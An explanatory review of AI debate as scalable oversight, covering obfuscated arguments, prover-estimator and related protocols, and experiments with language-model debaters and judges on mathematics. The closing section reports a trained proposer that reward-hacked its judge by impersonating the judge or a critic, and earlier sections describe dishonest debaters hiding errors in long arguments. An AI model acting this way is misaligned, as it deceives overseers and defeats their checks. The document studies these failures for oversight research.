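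Small doubts about individual steps add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument depends on 30 independent steps all being right. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 74 percent chance, and at 96 percent per step it has a 29 percent chance. A judge who can't tell 96 percent from 100 percent on a single step therefore can't tell a sound argument from one that is probably wrong.

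Judges who instead distrust arguments that differ from the debater's actual reasons for believing the answer would also distrust some honest experts. An expert may reach an answer quickly through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust. The expert then has to justify each of these to the judge or do without them, and either may require a long argument unlike their own reasoning. In the iceberg argument, Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate reached one of the sub-claims. To fix this, they would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

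### From PSPACE to MA

The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues and its extension to NEXP both assume that the debaters can find a single false step in an argument of exponential length. Barnes and Christiano hoped that AI systems with limited computing power could still do this, by having compact ways of thinking about such problems and unpacking whichever small part of the argument the judge needed to see. They concluded from obfuscated arguments that this was too optimistic, because a compact way of reaching the right answer may not help a debater find the error in someone else's argument.

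When debaters have realistic computing power, debate can settle only problems in MA, a complexity class named after Merlin, who writes a short proof, and Arthur, who checks it. This means the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full.

Within this limit, debate can still save the judge a great deal of work, because the debaters can check an argument that would take a person years to read and the judge has to look at only one step. But debate no longer lets the judge trust arguments that are too long for the debaters themselves to check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90 percent confident in far more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

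Barnes and Christiano thought that, besides short arguments, one could trust arguments that remain correct unless many of their steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails only if at least 100 are wrong. If it has failed, someone who checks 22 random steps has about a 90 percent chance of finding a bad one. If a single bad step made the argument fail, they would have to check 900 steps for the same chance. Later protocols build on this difference, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough.

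### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

In the comments on the December 2020 update, one reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert may find an argument suspicious without being able to explain why to the judge. They may only have a feeling, from solving many physics problems, that this approach will get messy.

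Barnes gave Filan the example of a debate about mechanics, where she might suspect an argument about forces because arguments about energy are usually simpler. She would have no such sense of what is normal in quantum physics. If her opponent in the mechanics debate replied that forces had worked better in their experience, the two would have to compare their experience. In principle, one debater could state how often each approach had worked in each half of all the problems they had ever seen, and the other could dispute one of the halves. But neither would remember the problems well enough, so the honest debater would again have to guess.

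### Writing everything out first

Another reader proposed that each debater begin by writing a complete argument in language the judge can understand. Each would then read the other's argument and quote any passage that was contradictory or unsupported. The reply was that this works and is close to how the researchers expected to run debate in practice. However, it covers only questions with arguments short enough to write out, so it stays within MA.

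Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe reviewing a large change to a program without narrowing. The reviewer could no longer ask for details only about the function that looked wrong, so the model that wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For some questions, it may not be possible to give the full argument at all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model can learn a quick way of solving a problem from its training data, while an argument that a person could check might be as long as the data itself.

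### Were the physics questions a fair test?

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) argued that the physics results were weak evidence about other subjects. Some of the questions confuse even people with doctorates in physics, and someone who can solve such a problem one way often cannot judge a different solution. Ngo noted that nobody had yet seen how top physicists with relevant expertise would respond to the arguments, and thought a few weeks of practice on everyday physics might be enough to refute them.

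The researchers had no evidence against this. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, they answered "Not systematically" and added that AI models might be able to use the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. They had judged the difficulty themselves, knowing how they had made the arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation had "emerged naturally" in this work and was likely to recur in some settings. That is a fair description of the water-pipe debate, but one person played both sides, so the debate is weak evidence of how often obfuscation would happen between experts.

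The logic construction can be used outside physics, but it needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. Experts can settle more of the statements close to a question, so a dishonest debater would have to look harder for uncertain ones that still bear on it. A comment on the 2024 post argued that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which is easy when the leaves are claims about prime factors but may be demonstrably hard in many other subjects. The commenter suggested trying to construct such an argument about a primality test to see what gets in the way.

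Ngo also objected that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. In his rough summary of history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then began testing predictions and soon had the scientific and industrial revolutions. Testing a prediction could settle some disputes about icebergs, but it would help less with a derivation in mathematics, the exception Ngo allowed for. Trying small cases can expose some false sub-claims, but a few trials will almost certainly not find a factor of RSA-2048.

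Barnes and Christiano disagreed with Ngo partly about what debate is for. They wanted a method that could elicit all of a model's knowledge. Ngo thought this was unrealistic, since people cannot put much of their own knowledge into words even when they are trying to help. He would have considered debate useful if it reliably elicited part of a model's knowledge.

Rohin Shah reviewed the update in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021) and was not sure that obfuscated arguments would be a problem in practice. He thought existing techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with them, but did not say how, and described himself as very confused about the question. The difficulty remains in theory, and in October 2026 Li and colleagues still described it as a major obstacle for earlier work on provably correct debate.

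### Signs of an obfuscated argument

The examples have several features in common that a person running a debate could look for:

- A debater is confident that the conclusion is false but doubts all the sub-claims about equally, as the honest debater did in the ball example.
- The debater's choice of what to dispute looks random. With language models, organisers could restart the debate from the same point 20 times, shuffling the order of the sub-claims. A model that knows where the error is should nearly always dispute the same one.
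- The debaters' probabilities get closer together as the debate narrows. If the honest debater has found a real error, they should instead move apart, until one side is confident that the last step is right and the other that it is wrong.
- The judge finds that the last step is correct, but the losing debater still has a separate argument against the conclusion that nobody has answered, like the one about perpetual motion.
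- The argument fails if any one of its steps is wrong, and it has far more steps than the debaters could check.

Organisers cannot tell from these signs which debater is honest, because a dishonest debater can pretend to have vague doubts about every step of a sound argument. If organisers declared such debates undecided, a dishonest debater could force a draw whenever the correct answer needed a long argument.

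## Choosing the step when neither debater can find the error

An honest debater who knows that a conclusion is false but cannot find the error has to guess which sub-claim to dispute, and in a long obfuscated argument the guess is nearly always wrong. Three proposed protocols are relevant to this problem. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) requires the debaters to write out the whole derivation, so that the honest debater can search all of it. Prover-estimator debate (2025) requires only probabilities from the honest debater, and the opponent must choose what to discuss next. In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, the honest debater still guesses, but the only arguments allowed are those in which a guess has a fair chance of finding an error.

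| Protocol | Who picks the step | What the debaters write out | Which derivations it can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The challenger, after checking every step | The whole derivation | Any that the debaters can write out and check in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover, after seeing the estimator's probabilities | One set of sub-claims per round | Those whose conclusion survives small errors, if the prover can answer every sub-claim |
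| Li and colleagues' protocol | The challenger, by a weighted random draw | One set of sub-claims per round | Those whose conclusion survives small errors, if the defender can answer every sub-claim |

### Writing out the whole derivation

In the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, the defender writes out every step, the challenger names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Extra power does not help a dishonest defender, because the challenger can check every step, and it does not help a dishonest challenger, who can only name correct steps. This works even if a single wrong step ruins the derivation.

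Steps that depend on human opinion are harder because people may answer the same question differently. For these, the theorem uses a number K, which limits how far small errors can move the final answer. If the probability of each judgement is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K points. The number of opinions the judge must collect on the disputed step grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a derivation with 1,000 steps, that square root is about 32, but K can be close to 1,000 if every step is a judgement call that must come out right. The published constants are also so large that the rules require around 20 million opinions on the disputed step even when K is 1, so an actual debate would have to use far fewer.

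Length is a more basic obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model whose own way of solving a problem is short but uses steps that people cannot judge. If it takes 1,000 such steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, the full derivation has a million steps. With one level of recursion, the defender writes out the 1,000 steps of the short version, the challenger picks one, and the defender expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the defender fills the short version with claims that neither side can settle, the challenger has to expand all of them to find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as future work when they presented doubly-efficient debate at a conference in 2024.

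*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also proposes a way to expose such a defender. The challenger sets related problems that it has built from known answers. For example, a defender who claims to know which ranges contain factors of a huge number should be able to identify such ranges for other huge numbers, and the challenger can make one by multiplying two primes. This works for some kinds of problem but not others, because the challenger must be able to build a problem from its answer.

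### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the prover gives an answer and splits it into sub-claims, and the estimator says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The prover then picks one sub-claim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that sub-claim, and in the last round the judge decides a sub-claim that isn't split any further. If neither side can find the error, the prover loses because it has to point to a fault in the probabilities, whereas under the older rules the honest debater lost.

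Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may not know where they are any better than the reviewer does. The reviewer can still doubt each part of the function a little.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90 percent is too low, the sub-claim is true nine times in ten, and the prover gains 0.1, the difference between 0.9 and 1. One time in ten it is false, and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is zero whether the prover says 90 percent is too low or too high.

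A prover who secretly knew which sub-claim was false could pick it, say "too high", and gain 0.9. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge, as they would if they were copies of one model. A stronger or very different model acting as prover could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against.

The estimator also has to account for how the sub-claims depend on each other. If ten sub-claims were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, all ten would be true 35 percent of the time, which contradicts the estimate that the main claim is false. The estimator therefore assigns a probability to every combination of true and false answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and the theory covers only a small, fixed number of sub-claims per round.

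After each round, the organisers use the estimator's probabilities to draw one random combination of truth values for the sub-claims, and work out whether it would make the main claim true. They compare the result with the probability the estimator gave that claim in the previous round. The prover gains points if the result differs in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other. An estimator who calls a claim improbable and then gives its sub-claims probabilities that make it likely will lose points.

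An honest prover beats a dishonest estimator by picking, in each round, a sub-claim the estimator is wrong about. Suppose the prover's answer is right but the estimator gives it a 20 percent chance, an error of 80 points, and that errors in the sub-claims can grow at most fourfold on their way to the main claim. To stay consistent, the estimator must then be wrong by at least 20 points about some sub-claim. The prover picks that one, and in the next round the estimator must be wrong by at least 5 points about something. Because the error can shrink to a quarter each time, the rules make each round count four times as much as the one before. If the judge decides a leaf at that point, a 5-point error carries the same penalty as an 80-point error would have at the start.

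The prover also receives a small reward at the beginning, which is larger if the estimator agrees with the prover's answer. An honest estimator agrees, on average, about as often as the answer is right, so the prover does best by answering correctly. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, trainers can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, which stays below a known threshold if the models cannot find suitable arguments for the right answers.

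### What the theorem proves about the estimator

A dishonest prover could still win if the estimator's probabilities had a pattern of errors that the prover could learn to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can avoid such a pattern without using much more computing power than the prover. Their construction starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability, then adjusts these estimates whenever the prover can tell them from the truth on average. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer tell the difference.

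But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, and computing them could take exponentially long. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to find it. Trainers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one that is close to it.

The original main theorem, published in June 2025, contained a mistake. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and a corrected version with all three as co-authors appeared in July 2026. The mistake concerned stability, the requirement that small errors about the sub-claims cannot overturn the main claim. The first version defined small errors using conditional probabilities, the chance that a sub-claim is true if certain others are. The corrected version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

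The two measures differ greatly when sub-claims are linked. In the example with ten sub-claims, each has an overall probability of 90 percent, but if the first nine are true, the tenth must be false. Suppose all ten are true and the estimator gives these same probabilities. The estimator is off by 10 points on every sub-claim by the corrected measure, and by 100 points on the tenth by the original measure. The debate carries only the overall probability of the chosen sub-claim into the next round, so any error has to show up in that probability.

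Under the corrected definition, an argument is stable with parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every ε. Whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

The fourfold growth in the earlier example corresponds to a ρ of 4. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument.

### Drawing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same arguments. The defender splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The challenger may object that the conclusion depends too heavily on small errors. If the objection is right, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on it.

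One example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who disputes one of the 66 at random therefore picks a false sub-claim at least a quarter of the time. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to remove the majority, and a random pick may find it only one time in 50.

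To extend this to other kinds of argument, call a set of sub-claims critical if changing the answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each sub-claim a weight t of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total that meets this condition:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

where q is the number of sub-claims. The challenger draws each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims that the defender answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the draw lands on one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

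With 66 papers out of 99, every critical set includes at least 17 of the 66, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 is a critical set by itself and gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. This ρ is the number in the corrected definition of stability.

The weights can differ between sub-claims. Suppose the claim also requires that the papers measured the right thing. That sub-claim is a critical set by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises to about 4.9. The challenger should therefore draw it about one time in five, compared with one time in 67 if all 67 sub-claims were equally likely to be drawn.

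To find the weights, the challenger has to understand how the argument fits together. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the theorem for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honest play by either side also works against any opponent, while the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they did no experiments.

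### How many debates it takes

The chance of reaching a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ in each round. If the debate recurses to depth d, the chance that it ends on a false leaf is therefore at least

ρ⁻ᵈ

For example, with ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least one in 64. A dishonest defender could win 63 of every 64 debates. But an honest defender never loses when the judge is perfect, so the organisers can repeat the debate and reject the answer after a single loss. About 290 debates give a 99 percent chance of catching a false answer. This is far less work than checking every leaf of the full argument, which has 970,299 leaves if each claim rests on 99 sub-claims.

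The calculation assumes that the judge never errs. With a judge who is wrong about one leaf in 100, an honest defender would lose at least one of the 290 debates about 95 percent of the time. The organisers would instead have to compare how often defenders lose, which takes more debates and works only if the judge's error rate is well below one in 64. Ought's judges probably made mistakes far more often than that. Systematic mistakes would be worse. In a comment on the 2025 post, one reader worried that a prover could choose sub-claims that people are biased towards believing, and Irving agreed that this was a big issue.

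Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. They considered a checker who can see the whole tree of sub-claims, has an honest challenger's help, and can ask about any leaf. If ρ is the sensitivity at every level, a checker who asks m questions can distinguish a true conclusion from a false one with an advantage of at most m · ρ⁻ᵈ. To be right 90 percent of the time, the checker must ask at least 0.8ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and depth d = 3, that is 52 questions.

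The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can ask questions and get answers but cannot examine how the judge reaches them. It also assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If the checker has asked about only a few leaves, someone could change the answers to a critical set of the others, and the answers the checker received would stay the same. There are stronger methods for checking ordinary programs, but they require the program's code, and no such code is available for human judgement.

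This bound still applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though the judge checks only one step. The bound also counts every leaf that the challenger checks by predicting what the judge would say, and in doubly-efficient debate the challenger has to check every leaf.

### Proofs whose steps must all hold

In a mathematical proof, every step usually has to be right. Suppose a proof has 10 sub-claims at each level and a depth of 3. Any one sub-claim is a critical set, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 10. The proof has 1,000 leaves, and a debate has a one in 1,000 chance of ending on the false one, so narrowing does no better than picking a leaf at random. The organisers would need about 4,600 debates to have a 99 percent chance of catching an error, while reading every leaf once would take 1,000 checks.

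Dividing the proof differently does not help. Halving it gives two parts that must both hold, so ρ is 2. A derivation of 1,024 steps has a depth of 10, and 2¹⁰ is again 1,024. Several complete proofs of the same theorem do not help either. If the theorem is false, three ten-step proofs must each contain an error, but picking a step at random from any of them may still find the error only one time in ten.

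Such a proof fails the stability condition because its conclusion can be false while each sub-claim's probability barely changes. If one of the 1,000 leaves is false and nobody knows which, each leaf still has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. A dishonest estimator can exploit this against a correct proof by saying that the theorem is false and that each leaf is 99.9 percent likely to be true. When the judge finds that the last leaf is true, the estimator is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for a broken proof with one hidden error, so it is hard to tell the two proofs apart from the debate.

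The protocols handle this by rejecting correct and false proofs alike. Under Li and colleagues' rules, if the organisers allow a sensitivity of at most 4, the defender of a correct ten-part proof loses in the first round. A dishonest defender with a false proof of the same form also loses. The restriction makes the protocols less useful, because some correct answers cannot win, but it preserves soundness, the guarantee against rewarding false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that one should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements.

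The prover needs only one stable argument for the answer, even if every other argument is unstable. In a 2025 post, written before the correction to the definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each claim the judge would decide. Their method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, takes a majority vote over the evidence. They also pointed out that a judge may be unable to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

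### Barnes's objection

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether such arguments are a problem for debate. She wrote that the protocol did not solve her original examples and that its definition of stability excluded any argument "where errors can accumulate", including proofs that need every step.

She had always seen the problem as how to accept good long arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, because a judge could already achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading. The corrected version kept the title, but its abstract describes the protocol as a way to "mitigate" the problem.

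Irving agreed with Barnes's main point. He wrote that most debate experiments since hers had been too small to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more human trials and datasets designed to test for it. Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, asked why Barnes did not see the result as a bigger advance, since it showed that obfuscation need not threaten soundness. Barnes replied that soundness had never been the difficulty.

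The objection is right about the original examples. In the RSA-2048 debate, for instance, both the proof that the primality test works and the false claim that no range contains a factor depend on every part being right. Prover-estimator debate would reject the false claim, but it might also reject the proof. It adds a way to reject unstable arguments without the judge having to recognise them.

Barnes also weakened her earlier case by saying it was plausible that her general method for constructing obfuscated arguments did not work, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her physics trials might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence.

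She suggested a protocol that tests whether the debaters can tell which part of an argument contains a flaw, if there is one. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians can quickly check a proposed lemma about the primality test, but nobody can quickly check whether a given range contains a factor. A protocol that used this difference could accept long proofs that the three existing protocols either reject or require the debaters to write out. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility, since their challenger doesn't use its own ability to solve the sub-problems.

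Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge would decide whether that proof uses another particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so checking steps would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

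### A first attempt at training

The theory covers models that play the game well, but models first have to learn to do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advised trainers to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with language models.

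Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. In every iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts on the sub-claims. Every fifth iteration, they also trained the prover by reinforcement learning to earn more reward.

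Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations.

A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version shows part of the reason. The prover's first sub-claim did not represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout, even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou think these failures made each other worse, because incoherent sub-claims made the judge's verdicts noisy, the noise made it harder for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gave the prover little useful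 reward.

Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that rules which reward honesty in theory may not give models a signal they can learn from. They do not think the result refutes the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The evidence for that is weak, because models that cannot split a claim into relevant parts are not really carrying out the protocol, and the paper lists small models and shallow debates as limitations. Guan and Hou also describe two comparison conditions, a model answering alone and a debate with an ordinary challenger, but give no accuracy figures for either.

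The trial did not test narrowing on derivations or include deliberately obfuscated arguments. It also trained the estimator on verdicts about the sub-claims, which the judge could give because the questions were easy. Nobody can supply those verdicts in the cases prover-estimator debate is meant for.

Guan and Hou suggest solving the problems one at a time. Researchers would first make sure the judge's verdicts are consistent, then collect coherent sub-claims and train the estimator on them, then let the two models compete, and finally add hidden errors.

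### Letting a computer check every step

Mathematicians can avoid choosing a step by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every inference. This works even if the proof is not stable and no one could guess where an error might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to verify their 2023 theorem about debates with noisy human judgement.

A much larger case came on November 20, 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A challenger would have almost no chance of guessing the location of a single bad line, and would need 25 rounds of halving to find it even if they knew every intermediate result.

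In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct one day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result, and several independent programs written in different languages had then checked the proof.

The community still had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right thing. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly that statement. People therefore had to judge only a short definition rather than the 17 million lines.

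Many derivations are only partly mathematical. Lean can check the algebra in an argument about a floating iceberg, but not whether the equations describe the iceberg. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might require Lean proofs for the mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

This could make some long derivations much easier to debate, because a computer-checked sub-claim no longer needs a weight. If a claim rests on ten sub-claims that must all hold and Lean has verified eight of them, ρ falls from 10 to 2. At a depth of 3, if the proportion is the same at every level, the number of leaves in doubt falls from 1,000 to 8, few enough for a person to read them all.

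## What debates between language models on mathematics show

Language models can hold far more debates than people can, and on mathematics problems researchers can check each verdict against a known answer. In most of these debates, however, a critic comments freely on a whole solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is right. The critic does not have to name one faulty step, the judge does not rule on a single step in isolation, and the debate does not recurse. These experiments can show whether a critic helps a judge, but they provide only indirect evidence about narrowing.

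In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an early study by Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind, weak models judged debates between stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and other subjects. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in some reading-comprehension experiments, where the judge could not see the text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

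### A critic's comments on olympiad problems

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic helps a weak judge assess a stronger model's work. Their May preprint covered programming and logic puzzles, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics in June. The critic read the proposer's whole solution and said whether it agreed and why, but it did not have to pick out one step. Two rounds of rebuttals followed, with no rule requiring them to address a narrower question. The judge then decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct.

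In their version of consultancy, there was no critic and the proposer defended its own solution. It therefore never had to argue for an answer it had not chosen, unlike the consultants in the 2023 reading-comprehension experiment. The researchers also tried both formats without the later speeches, so that the judge saw either the solution with the critic's opening comment or the solution alone.

They scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", let P be the share of solutions receiving that verdict that deserve it, and R the share of solutions deserving it that receive it. The score for the verdict is

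F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A perfect judge scores 1.

The problems came from three collections of competition mathematics: IMO-AnswerBench, UCMO and the hard part of OlymMATH. Each row below covers 721 to 745 problems. The numbers in the models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Debaters | Judge | Full debate | Solution and critic's opening | Consultancy | Solution alone |
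|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

In every row, debate scored higher than consultancy, but consultancy scored lower than the solution alone, so hearing the proposer defend itself made these judges worse. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from the less capable pairings and found that a full consultancy led judges to agree wrongly much more often than the other formats did. The fairest measure of the critic's help is therefore the difference between the solution with the critic's opening and the solution alone. By this measure, the critic helped in only one of the three mathematics pairings, the largest Qwen models, where the difference is 0.068. It is slightly negative for gpt-oss and zero for the smallest pairing.

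The rebuttals had little effect on the mathematics scores, changing them by −0.019, +0.019 and −0.050 in the three rows, and made no clear difference on programming or logic. This is weak evidence about the later rounds of a narrowed debate, because both sides kept arguing about the whole solution in these rebuttals.

### Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 reading-comprehension experiment, raised two objections in a comment on the post. He worried that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who give both verdicts about equally often. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random and says "correct" half of the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who guesses "correct" 90 percent of the time has a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so it could score lower without making their judgement any worse.

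Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite fault. In one set of consultancies on logic puzzles, the judge accepted every answer and was right 60.8 percent of the time, because 60.8 percent of the answers were correct. They recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts to the share of wrong ones that it rejects and subtracts 1. A judge that guesses gets zero on average, however often it says "correct". By this measure, debate was still significantly better than consultancy in two of the three mathematics pairings.

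They also published accuracy figures. For the largest Qwen models on mathematics, the gap of 0.155 in macro-F1 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, or 6.3 points if right and wrong solutions count equally. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points for gpt-oss and by 1.5 points for the smallest pairing, where the gain could be due to chance. The effect survived Michael's objection, but it looks much smaller when measured as accuracy.

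Michael's other objection was that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an adversary. He thought the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that research on oversight needs to test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they wanted to train models on both this game and a zero-sum one. The objection also matters for narrowing, because evasion, looping and shifting definitions are tactics of a debater trying to win with a wrong answer.

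### Judges who repeat the critic

A judge who decides one step is supposed to check it, but Elasky and colleagues found that some judges do not check even a specific objection. In samples of the programming transcripts, they measured how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It summarised the critic's claims instead of testing them. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67 percent to 25–53 percent, while the larger Qwen judge almost always checked.

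The judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong. With the largest Qwen models, judge recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smallest pairing. Elasky and colleagues did not say which subjects these figures cover. Some of the fall is expected, because critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems. Still, they concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic being better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping".

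Narrowing could help with this, since a judge can check one step more easily than a whole solution. It could also make the problem worse, because a judge who sees only the step has less information for noticing that the critic is wrong. None of these debates tested either possibility.

The May preprint left mathematics out of its main results because the final answer turned out to be a poor guide to whether the argument was sound. In one pilot debate, the proposer had to find the largest value of a ratio over certain sequences. It asserted that a steadily decreasing sequence was best, and the critic accepted this without a proof and went on to the arithmetic. The final number was right, so the critic's approval counted as a success on the benchmark. In another debate, about handing out sweets to 25 students, the critic called the derivation "logically sound" and confirmed an incorrect answer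 of 300.

Language models fairly often reach a right answer through a faulty argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions and recorded the first false step, if any, in each. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. If the judge decides only whether the final answer is right, the critic has no reason to narrow the debate to an error of this kind.

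### Training a proposer against a critic

Google DeepMind's experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is limited as a test of narrowing in the same ways. The critic could attack any part of the solution, the judge decided whether the final answer was right, and at most one rebuttal followed. But the experiment used the debates to train models, as the 2018 proposal intended.

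Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The model played both proposer and critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times and stayed the same throughout training. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Training by debate did not use the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure how well it worked.

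In the comparison condition, the proposer had no critic and learned to exploit the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose and then fell. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90 percent of cases by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

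With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The highest accuracies on problems held back from training were:

| Training reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

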